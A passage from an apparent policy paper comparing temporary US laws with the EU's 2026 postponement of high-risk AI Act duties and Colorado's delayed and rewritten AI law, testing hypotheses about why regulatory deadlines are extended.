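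American states' experience mostly supports Kysar's doubts about review. From 1976, about half of the states or more passed laws that would close government agencies unless the legislature renewed them after a review. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, the summary of a book-length study, reports that legislatures rubber-stamped most of these renewals. Twelve states later gave up the reviews because of their cost, intense lobbying and disappointing results, according to a survey that Underhill and Ayres cite. But agencies are the kind of temporary arrangement most likely to survive, because they have staff, budgets and people who rely on them, while a disclosure rule for chatbots has no comparable workforce to defend it.

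Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that Kysar's argument is convincing for tax but that she applies it too broadly. The disagreement is limited, because Kysar's presumption against temporary laws is weaker for emergencies and experiments, and Gersen's case for them is strongest for new and uncertain risks. Rules for a new technology fit Gersen's argument better than a tax credit does, if someone collects the information and legislators use it.

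### Three temporary protections that became permanent

The table compares four well-known temporary laws, plus a set of health-insurance credits that expired at the end of 2025.

| Law | Who gained from it | Who opposed renewal | If Congress did nothing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tax credit | Firms that do research | No comparably organised group | Firms lost the credit | Renewed 16 times, permanent in 2015 |
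| Internet Tax Freedom Act | Internet providers and customers | State and local governments | States could tax internet access | Renewed repeatedly, permanent in 2016 |
| Satellite television licence | Satellite companies and some viewers | Broadcasters and film studios | Companies lost the licence | Renewed five times, permanent in narrower form in 2019 |
| Assault weapons ban | People the ban might protect | Gun-rights groups | Firms could make and sell the weapons again | Lapsed in 2004 |
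| Enhanced health-insurance credits | Insurance buyers and insurers | Most Republicans in Congress | Credits returned to a lower level | Lapsed at the end of 2025 |

Congress created the research tax credit in 1981 to encourage companies to spend more on research and development. It renewed the credit 16 times before making it permanent in 2015, so the average term was about two years, slightly longer than that of the interim copyright extensions. The credit was one of the temporary tax breaks known as tax extenders, which Congress often renews in a single bill.

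Congress sometimes missed the deadline, but it usually restored the credit retroactively, so companies could claim it for the lapsed period. The exception was a one-year lapse starting in mid-1995, which Congress never covered. Companies therefore risked losing the credit when it expired, but the loss was usually temporary, unlike the expiry of a copyright.

The companies that claimed the credit had a clear reason to organise, while its cost was spread across all taxpayers, much as Olson's theory predicts. Eyal-Cohen uses the credit as her main example of a temporary law that gained supporters over time, including trade associations, non-profit organisations and federal agencies. The interest hypothesis explains this record as well as the renewal hypothesis does, because the best-organised group wanted the credit to continue. Kysar's account is harder to reconcile with the credit becoming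 permanent, since that ended the renewals that had given legislators regular chances to ask for support.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is closer to the proposed federal moratoriums on state AI laws, because it stopped states from using a power they would otherwise have had. For three years it barred them from taxing internet access or placing special taxes on online trade. This benefited internet providers and their customers at the expense of state and local governments, which lost potential revenue and were organised enough to object.

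Congress renewed the moratorium in 2001, 2004 and 2007, and several more times from 2014, before making it permanent in February 2016. By 2003, a senator whom Gersen cites was already calling it a "supposedly temporary law". In response to the states' opposition, Congress let those that had taxed internet access before the moratorium continue for many years, and the permanent law gave them until mid-2020. Some senators also tried to make renewal conditional on a bill to help states collect sales tax from online shops, much as Sensenbrenner had tied copyright extension to the restaurants' music exemption, but Congress made the moratorium permanent without passing that bill.

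This history suggests that organised opposition from states may not be enough to end a federal moratorium. But an AI moratorium would create a different kind of opposition from a ban on taxing internet access. Most people like the idea of an untaxed connection, and nobody had to prove that the ban was safe. An AI moratorium could stop states from protecting residents against specific harms, so more of the public might want it to expire.

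The satellite television licence, which Congress created in 1988, had much stronger opponents. It let satellite companies carry distant broadcast stations to homes that could not get a good signal with an aerial. The companies paid a statutory royalty instead of negotiating with the owner of every programme. Because the licence limited copyright, broadcasters and film studios, both major copyright owners, wanted it to end, while satellite companies wanted it renewed.

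Congress renewed satellite companies' licence to carry distant television stations in 1994, 1999, 2004, 2010 and 2014. Before the next deadline in 2019, broadcasters argued that satellite companies could now carry local stations almost everywhere and no longer needed the distant ones. Congress made the licence permanent that December but restricted it to serving a few groups, such as lorry drivers, owners of recreational vehicles and households in areas without a full set of local network stations. Companies could use it only if they also provided local stations in every television market in the country.

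Neither side got everything it wanted, and the interest hypothesis is hard to apply to such a case because it is difficult to tell in advance which side was better organised. The renewal hypothesis correctly predicts that the licence would survive, but not that it would shrink. Opponents of the protection itself obtained a narrower version, as happened with the 2018 law on old recordings. Congress also had new information about changes in television to act on at the deadline, as Gersen would hope, although lobbyists on both sides supplied much of it.

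### A duty that lapsed and one that Congress kept renewing

The assault weapons ban differed from the other laws because it restricted firms instead of helping them. It prohibited the manufacture of certain semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for civilian use. Underhill and Ayres note that the Act also directed the Attorney General to study the ban's effect on violent and drug-related crime. In theory, the combination of a deadline and a required study should help legislators make a considered decision.

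In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the federal assault weapons ban for ten years, by amending a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters no longer wanted it with the amendment attached, and the Senate rejected the whole bill 90 to 8. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired on 13 September.

A majority of the Senate had therefore supported renewal, but the ban still lapsed. The vote suggests that opponents could not have repealed a permanent ban, which is good evidence that the default matters. The case also supports the interest hypothesis, since the gun lobby had openly opposed the ban. It is evidence against the idea that any rule becomes hard to remove after ten years in place.

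By contrast, Congress repeatedly renewed a temporary provision of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 that required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. It renewed the requirement in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006, even though some of the governments bound by it had objected. The requirement stopped operating in 2013 because the Supreme Court struck down the formula used to decide which places it covered.

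Temporary duties can be renewed repeatedly, at least when they have organised defenders. Civil-rights groups had a strong, lasting interest in the voting rules, and many legislators did not want to be seen voting against them. Renewal of an AI duty would depend partly on whether some group defended it as persistently at each deadline. Neither the gun case nor the voting case closely matches AI regulation, because gun owners are far more numerous than AI developers, and the voting rules bound governments rather than firms.

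### Tax and health provisions that expired at the end of 2025

The 2017 tax law included 23 provisions that lowered individual income taxes until the end of 2025, an unusually large test of whether Congress renews temporary benefits. Underhill and Ayres report that the expiry dates reduced the law's projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and that critics expected Congress to extend the tax cuts anyway. In July 2025, almost six months before the deadline, Congress made most of the individual tax cuts permanent.

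Congress let an increase in health-insurance credits expire at the end of 2025. It had introduced the increase in 2021 for people who buy their own insurance, and extended it in 2022. Insurers, hospitals and millions of people whose premiums would otherwise rise wanted another extension. In December 2025 a three-year extension won 51 votes in the Senate against 48, but it needed 60 to proceed.

The strength of organised interests alone does not easily explain the two outcomes, since insurers and hospitals are among the best-organised groups in American politics. Party control seems to matter more here. Republicans held both houses and the presidency, and they had passed the 2017 tax cuts, whereas Democrats had passed the larger health credits without Republican votes. The credits expired even though they had been in force for almost five years and Congress had extended them earlier under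 a different majority.

A smaller benefit, the Work Opportunity Tax Credit, also expired on 31 December 2025. It rewards employers for hiring people who often struggle to find work, such as some veterans and the long-term unemployed. Congress had let it lapse before and then restored it retroactively, as it usually did with the research credit, so the expiry of a tax credit is weak evidence that it has ended for good. A legislature can pay a company for last year's hiring, but retroactive renewal is much less useful for a duty such as warning customers, because the company can't go back and give the warnings that were due last year.

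## The European Union's postponement of its high-risk AI rules

In July 2026 the European Union (EU) postponed the strictest duties in its AI Act, a few days before the first of them were due to start. The renewal hypothesis makes no prediction here, because the EU moved start dates, not expiry dates. Both of the other hypotheses predict a delay, because many firms wanted one and the technical standards they needed were unfinished. Only some of the Act's dates moved, and which ones moved is some evidence of whether the firms' wishes or the unfinished standards mattered more.

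### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties according to how much harm a system could do. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), an overview from the standards body Danish Standards, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes extensive duties on high-risk systems. It requires chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI and sets no specific requirements for low-risk tools such as spell checkers.

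The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is stand-alone systems used for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as choosing job applicants, assessing borrowers, policing and border control. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, mainly where the AI performs a safety function.

The requirements cover data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. A firm that sells a recruitment tool, for instance, must check the tool's training data for bias, document how the tool works and design it so that a person can oversee it. Before selling the tool, the firm must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the tool meets the requirements.

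These duties were to start in stages. The bans began in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began that August. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later.

The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms and relies on harmonised standards, written by European standards bodies, to turn them into concrete procedures. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A firm can comply without a standard, but it then has to work out what the Act requires and persuade regulators that it is right.

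### From a conditional start date to a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the standards. Under its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission would first formally decide that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available. The duties would begin six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for AI in products. If the Commission made no such decision in time, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

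The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, both had to approve the proposal, and both rejected the conditional start. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* reports that Parliament's committees thought it would create unacceptable uncertainty. On 18 March 2026, the committees approved fixed dates by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Parliament's announcement of the later plenary vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, reports that the full Parliament did the same on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, citing predictability and legal certainty.

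This objection was reasonable, because under the Commission's plan a firm selling a recruitment tool might have had only six months' notice of the date, which is short for a product that takes years to develop. The plan would also have let the Commission decide when a law passed by Parliament and the Council took effect.

However, the fixed dates that Parliament and the Council chose gave firms certainty and also the longest delay possible under the Commission's proposal, which had set those dates as backstops. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties would have begun on 1 September 2027 for stand-alone systems and 1 March 2028 for AI in products, three and five months earlier than they now will.

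The choice of fixed dates also slightly weakens the case for the pending-reform hypothesis. The conditional start would have ended the delay once the standards were ready. With fixed dates, the duties stay suspended until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early.

Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 7 May 2026. Matheson's *Provisional agreement reached on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation*, a law firm's summary, describes pressure from stakeholders to settle the text before 2 August. If the institutions had not acted by then, the stand-alone duties would have begun that day. Supporters of a delay therefore needed a new law before the deadline, just as copyright owners did before each expiry date.

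National ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May (Agence Europe, *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026). Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The EU published the law on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules' original start date.

### Which dates moved

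The table compares the original dates with those in the final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

| Rule | Original start date | New start date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
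| National test schemes for AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI content, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Marking of AI content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
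| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | – | 2 December 2026 | New rule |

The test schemes, which the Act calls regulatory sandboxes, let firms try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. Every member state must have at least one, so this postponement gave more time to governments rather than firms. The Council had wanted a later date, 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

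The marking rule requires providers of generative AI to label its output in a form that software can detect. The Commission proposed giving existing systems an extra six months to comply, and the Council agreed. Parliament wanted three months, and the institutions settled on four. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council's announcement of the final vote, describes this as a cut from six months to three, but 2 August to 2 December is four months.

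The Commission's proposal did not include the ban. Parliament and the Council each added one in March 2026, after a scandal over images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by designing a system for this purpose, or if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks adequate safeguards. Parliament and the Council wrote, debated and enacted the ban within a few months, and firms had until 2 December to comply.

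The new law also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect companies' premises, make companies' promises legally binding and impose fines. Banks and law enforcement agencies stay mainly under national supervision.

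The EU therefore relaxed one part of the Act while adding to another, which doesn't fit well with the idea that legislators were simply retreating from AI regulation.

### How late the standards were

The official reason for the delay is easy to verify. On 10 July 2026, just over three weeks before the stand-alone duties were originally due to begin, Danish Standards reported that the first European AI standard was still awaiting publication. National standards bodies had already approved the standard, which covers quality management, in a formal vote.

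The other standards were further behind. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were open for public comment until late July or August, and drafts on bias and data quality were not due to open for comment until September. Even after a standard was published, the Commission would have to accept it before firms that followed it could be legally presumed to comply.

The Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was also late. The Act had required it by February 2026, but the Commission had still not finished it. *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, a newsletter from the compliance company iubenda, reports that the Commission extended its consultation on the subject to 23 July. Some governments had also not yet designated the authorities that would enforce the rules or the independent bodies that would assess certain products.

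This is strong evidence that starting on time would have been costly and confusing, but it doesn't show that a delay was the only option. The EU could have started the duties in August 2026 and suspended fines for firms that made a reasonable effort, or delayed only the requirements that had no standard. The Commission did not compare options like these in an impact assessment. Its 2025 proposal called the changes technical and said there were no policy options to meaningfully test and compare. That claim is hard to accept for a delay of up to 16 months in the central part of the Act.

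The Commission estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs. The estimate doesn't separate out the savings from the delay, and it excludes the harm that biased or faulty systems might cause people in the meantime. The Commission argued that the proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it left the requirements and the range of regulated systems unchanged. But requirements that begin in December 2027 would not help a person whom a faulty recruitment tool rejects early that year.

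The institutions were also partly responsible for the problem they cited. The Commission was late with its guidance and governments were late in appointing authorities, so both had their own reasons to want more time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of firms, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels mainly gave itself more time.

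The postponement resembles the interim copyright extensions fairly closely, since Congress also moved dates while waiting for a revision it had to finish itself. But technical standards are a more definite thing to wait for than a political settlement between cable companies and film studios.

### Who asked for a delay and who opposed it

Firms and governments had publicly asked for a delay months before the Commission proposed one in November 2025. In June Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause, citing the missing standards. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year delay to the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who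 had written a report on European competitiveness for the Commission, called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

European Digital Rights, a network of civil-society groups, and BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, opposed weakening or delaying the Act's protections.

The Commission also heard from firms in private. It received 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, 513 to another in the autumn and 106 to a separate survey of smaller firms. It held many bilateral meetings and discussed its plans with national governments in June and September. These consultations covered EU digital law in general, so we can't tell from the totals how many respondents wanted the AI Act delayed. The law firm Cooley writes that industry and member states raised serious concerns about the pace of implementation.

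The delay was also part of a wider campaign to reduce regulation. In November 2024 EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution", and between February 2025 and June 2026 the Commission proposed ten packages of changes to EU law. These covered subjects such as farming, chemicals and sustainability reporting, where AI standards were irrelevant. The EU might therefore have relaxed the AI Act in some way even if the standards had been on time.

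The two members who steered the law through Parliament emphasised different reasons. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, stressed legal certainty and said the law preserved the AI Act's structure. Both statements appear in *AI Act*, the European Parliament's announcement of the June vote.

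The interest hypothesis does well on the basic test, because firms asked in writing for a delay and a delay followed. The Commission's change of position also suggests that pressure mattered, since the standards were already late when it ruled out a pause in July 2025. The Commission could reply that the problem became more serious as August 2026 approached, and that by November 2025 it was clear the standards would not be ready.

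But the firms asked for a two-year delay and got only 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for AI in products. They got no delay to the duties for general-purpose models, which began on time a month after the letter. Olson's theory would suggest the opposite pattern, since the few companies that build such models should find it easier to organise than the many firms with high-risk systems.

The pending-reform hypothesis explains this difference better. General-purpose developers already had a code of practice for compliance, while firms with high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. Timing may also explain it, since the duties for general-purpose models had already begun when the Commission made its proposal in November 2025, and suspending a duty that firms are already meeting is harder to justify than delaying one that hasn't started.

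Late standards probably determined which duties the EU delayed, and lobbying probably helped persuade the Commission to delay them at all. These two influences would be easier to separate if firms had asked to delay a duty that had not yet started and whose supporting documents were complete.

### What each side got

Firms gained several things besides time. Machinery manufacturers no longer have to follow most of the AI Act directly, although the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to machinery law by August 2028. The new law also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient will not count as high-risk for that reason. Companies that are too large to qualify as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets now get some of the relief that smaller firms already had.

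Parliament and the Council refused other requests from the Commission. Providers must register in a public database any system whose purpose is on the high-risk list but which they consider too limited to count as high-risk. The Commission had wanted to drop this rule, but the final law kept it and simplified registration. The Commission had also proposed to stop requiring firms to train their staff in AI. The final law still requires firms to support staff training, but it no longer requires a particular level of knowledge. It also allows firms to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias only when strictly necessary, a higher standard than the Commission had proposed.

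Parliament's position in March was more favourable to manufacturers than the final law. It would have treated every kind of regulated product, including medical devices and toys, the way the final law treats machinery. Negotiators limited that treatment to machinery. For other products, they gave the Commission the power to remove duties that overlap with existing safety law.

This may help explain why Parliament's majority shrank from 569 votes in March to 423 in June. The table shows how each political group voted on 16 June. Its figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, which draws on Parliament's official roll call.

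| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
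| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The 174 abstentions are not good evidence of opposition to the delay. Members of three right-wing groups accounted for 135 of them, and many of these members had probably backed the same new dates in March, when only 68 members voted against Parliament's position or abstained. Most Greens voted for the final law, perhaps because it contained the ban on sexual deepfakes. Like the US copyright bill of 1974, the law combined several measures, so we can't tell how many members would have voted for the delay alone.

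French members were unusually reluctant, with 57 abstaining, 9 voting against and only 7 in favour. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *AI Omnibus* that French Socialists voted against the final agreement. At most four could have done so, because only four members of the entire Socialist group voted against it.

The Council needed a qualified majority to adopt the postponement, meaning at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so support among governments was broad. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows that the decision was made at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers. The Council commonly adopts texts this way once ambassadors have settled them, which suggests that governments had no disagreements left to resolve.

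### Systems already on the market

Postponing the high-risk rules gives firms more time to prepare and lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. The exemption has no general end date, but a system loses it if its design changes significantly.

Under the original Act, a firm that first sold a recruitment tool in March 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from that first sale. Because the tool now goes on sale before the requirements take effect in December 2027, the firm can keep selling it afterwards without meeting them, as long as it makes no significant change to the design.

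The exemption applies to a type and model, not to individual units. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a medical device before 2 August 2028, it can keep making and selling identical units after that date. Parliament and the Council stated this in the preamble to the new law and called it a clarification of the existing exemption.

For AI in products, the EU delayed the duties by 12 months but moved the cut-off for exempting existing systems by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028. The original Act exempted only systems on the market before 2 August 2026, a year before the duties for products were to start. The new law ties the exemption to the date on which the duties begin, so if the EU postpones them again, the cut-off will move automatically.

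How much this matters depends on what regulators treat as a significant change. Many firms update their software every few weeks, and some of these updates will probably end the exemption. To avoid this, a firm might split a large change into small ones or leave an old design in place, which could keep worse systems in use for longer. Devices that rarely change could stay exempt for many years. The Commission has promised guidelines on when a modification is substantial, and these may matter as much as the start date.

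The rules are stricter for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. The original Act already set that date for existing systems, although Cooley lists it as a four-year postponement from August 2026. Because the stand-alone duties now start later but the 2030 deadline hasn't moved, the gap between them has shrunk from four years to two years and eight months.

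The exemption makes the postponement harder to undo. The EU could bring the start date forward, but firms that had relied on the exemption to launch products would object. The exemption was in the Act from the beginning, so legislators could foresee this effect when they moved the date.

### The prospect of a second delay

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties only once, so its record is not yet a ratchet. Colorado has postponed its AI law twice. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, still shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. No one appears to have formally proposed another postponement between that update and early December, though firms may well have raised the idea in private.

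Parliament and the Council wrote in the new law's preamble that the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays". But the law sets no penalty if the Commission misses that goal, and it no longer contains a mechanism that would move the date automatically. If the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless the EU passes another law.

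The 2026 law took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, with Parliament and the Council both treating it as urgent. At the same speed, the Commission would have to propose a second delay by about the end of March 2027 to stop the stand-alone duties from beginning that December. If it proposes one after the standards are complete, the pending-reform hypothesis will have failed for this case, and lobbying will be the more likely explanation.

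## Colorado's AI law: two postponements and a rewrite

In May 2024, Colorado enacted the first broad state AI law in the United States, but its duties for firms that use AI in important decisions had not taken effect by early December 2026. The state legislature moved the start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and then to 1 January 2027. The second postponement came with a rewrite that dropped several of the original duties before they took effect.

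### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, targeted algorithmic discrimination. It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of characteristics such as race or sex. Because the definition included impact, a firm could break the law without intending to discriminate. The Act applied to systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care.

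Developers of these systems and the firms that used them, which the Act called deployers, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists steps that would create a legal presumption that a firm had taken reasonable care. If an employer bought software to rank job applicants, for example, the developer had to give the employer the documents needed to assess the software's risks. The employer had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment and check every year that the software was not discriminating. It also had to tell applicants about the software, let them correct their data and, where technically feasible, let rejected applicants appeal to a person. If the employer discovered discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state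 attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies, signed the bill "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. According to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, he warned of a "complex compliance regime", and his administration had wanted a task force instead of a law. The attorney general's office, by contrast, worried that the bill contained too few safeguards. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and chief sponsor, had planned for Connecticut to pass a matching law, but its governor threatened a veto just before Colorado's final votes.

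Polis was willing to sign largely because the law would start so late. He told reporters that this left "ample time" for improvements (The Colorado Sun, 2024), and Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) quotes his request that industry and others use the time to "fine tune the provisions". When Rodriguez introduced the bill that April, its duties would have begun on 1 July 2025, according to DataGuidance's *Colorado* (2024), so legislators had already added seven months before passing it. Firms therefore had good reason to use the time before the start date to seek changes to the law as well as to prepare for it.

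### Industry and consumer positions

A week after Polis signed the law, industry groups complained to him in a joint letter that the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns remained unaddressed (AFSA, *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024). The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, argued that the definition of AI could describe all software. It also feared that people would appeal any decision they disliked, because they could not tell whether discrimination had caused it.

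Workday, which sells personnel software, disagreed. It congratulated Polis and called the law a critical first step. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, criticised the law's enforcement provisions and its exemption for small businesses but thought it was as good as he could hope for. He traced the law to a model bill written by a personnel-software company. A company that already tests its software for bias might welcome a law that makes its competitors do the same.

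In June 2024, weeks after the law was enacted, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's sponsor, Rodriguez, jointly promised to address concerns about it and said they were willing to delay enforcement, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### The 2025 special session

A state task force then spent about a year looking for a compromise. The legislature passed no changes in its 2025 regular session, and a last-minute attempt to postpone the start date also failed. *Colorado's AI Act*, Michael Simon's article for business lawyers, attributes the failed postponement to a filibuster by Representative Brianna Titone, another of the law's sponsors. Polis put AI back on the agenda in August, when he called a special session mainly to repair the state budget.

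Legislators introduced four rival bills. One would have repealed the Act and relied on general anti-discrimination law, another would have limited it to employment and public safety, and a third would have kept only minimal disclosure duties. Rodriguez's own bill would have replaced the 2024 provisions with a law centred on disclosure, according to the summary printed with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025).

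By Sunday 24 August, consumer groups, unions, educators, businesses and some technology firms had reached a tentative deal based on Rodriguez's bill. It collapsed overnight, mainly over liability. Simon explains that the bill would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so a successful plaintiff could collect all the damages from either one. If a court awarded a rejected applicant $100,000 and found the developer 30% at fault, the applicant could still demand the whole sum from the developer. The bill at first protected firms from this in some circumstances, but Rodriguez removed those protections on the Senate floor. He later tried to withdraw the liability clause, but it was too late to save the deal.

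Rodriguez said that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability", The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said only that the deal "fell short". Rodriguez then replaced the text of his bill with a change of date. The final version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), moves the date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026 and leaves the duties unchanged. The House first voted for 1 October but then accepted the Senate's earlier date, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025).

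The House passed the bill by 48 votes to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 3, the Alamosa Citizen reports. Titone took her name off it, saying she would not support "kicking the can down the road". The postponement gave legislators a limited time to try again to agree, as the deliberately short copyright extension of 1962 had done.

Public statements show who wanted this postponement. The Colorado Technology Association and the state's Chamber of Commerce both welcomed it, and the Sun reports that Polis and technology leaders had particularly hoped for it. The lobbying figures are less informative because the lobbyists did not all want the same thing. Simon cites an Axios count of roughly 150 lobbyists, hired by more than 100 companies and organisations to work on Rodriguez's bill. FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists the American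 Civil Liberties Union's lobbyists as supporting it and Amazon's as "monitoring" it.

Simon considered the outcome a defeat for the technology industry, because 150 lobbyists had won only a few months' delay and no change to the duties. He predicted that wholesale changes would be practically impossible so close to the new deadline, but the legislature made them nine months later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) was more accurate. It warned that if legislators amended the law in spring 2026 without moving the date again, the attorney general would have little time to write rules before 30 June.

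### The xAI lawsuit and the second postponement

A new group, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, proposed the replacement. According to Mondaq, the proposal let lenders combine the new notices with those that federal credit law already required, made firms keep compliance records for three years, and left details to the attorney general. The law that followed includes all of these provisions.

In April 2026, before the legislature had acted, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the 2024 law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), an update from a privacy group that supports state regulation, describes the suit. xAI argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and objected particularly to the requirements on algorithmic discrimination. The US Justice Department asked to join the case as part of a wider federal effort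 against state AI laws.

On 27 April a federal court issued a temporary restraining order blocking enforcement during the litigation, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Weiser also confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer while the replacement was pending. Rodriguez introduced the replacement on 1 May. It passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May (FastDemocracy, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

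Rodriguez had proposed replacing the 2024 law the previous August, so the lawsuit can't explain his willingness to do so, but it probably weakened his bargaining position. Before the suit, firms faced the original duties on 30 June if the legislature did nothing. After the court order, they could expect the law to go unenforced for at least some time, so the law's supporters had less to gain by holding out.

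### How the duties changed

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences an important decision about a person. This means the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The table compares the new law's main duties with those of the 2024 Act.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
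|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk management | Deployers must run a programme, assess impacts and review systems yearly | Removed |
| Reports to the attorney general | Firms must report discrimination or the risk of it within 90 days | Removed |
| Public statements | Firms must summarise their high-risk systems and how they manage the risks | Removed |
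| Documents for deployers | Developers must supply information for impact assessments | Developers must describe uses, training data, limits and human review |
| Notice before a decision | Deployers must notify the person | Kept, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Deployers must give the person information about it | Deployers must explain the system's role within 30 days |
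| Correcting data | Person may correct wrong data | Kept, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | Available if technically feasible | Available as far as commercially reasonable |
| Fixing violations | Defence for firms that correct violations and follow a recognised risk framework | Usually 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |

The replacement also settles the dispute over liability that ended the 2025 deal. Courts must divide liability between developers and deployers according to each one's share of the fault, and the law creates no new joint and several liability. In the example above, the developer would normally owe $30,000. A developer is not liable under these provisions if a deployer uses the system in a way the developer never intended or marketed.

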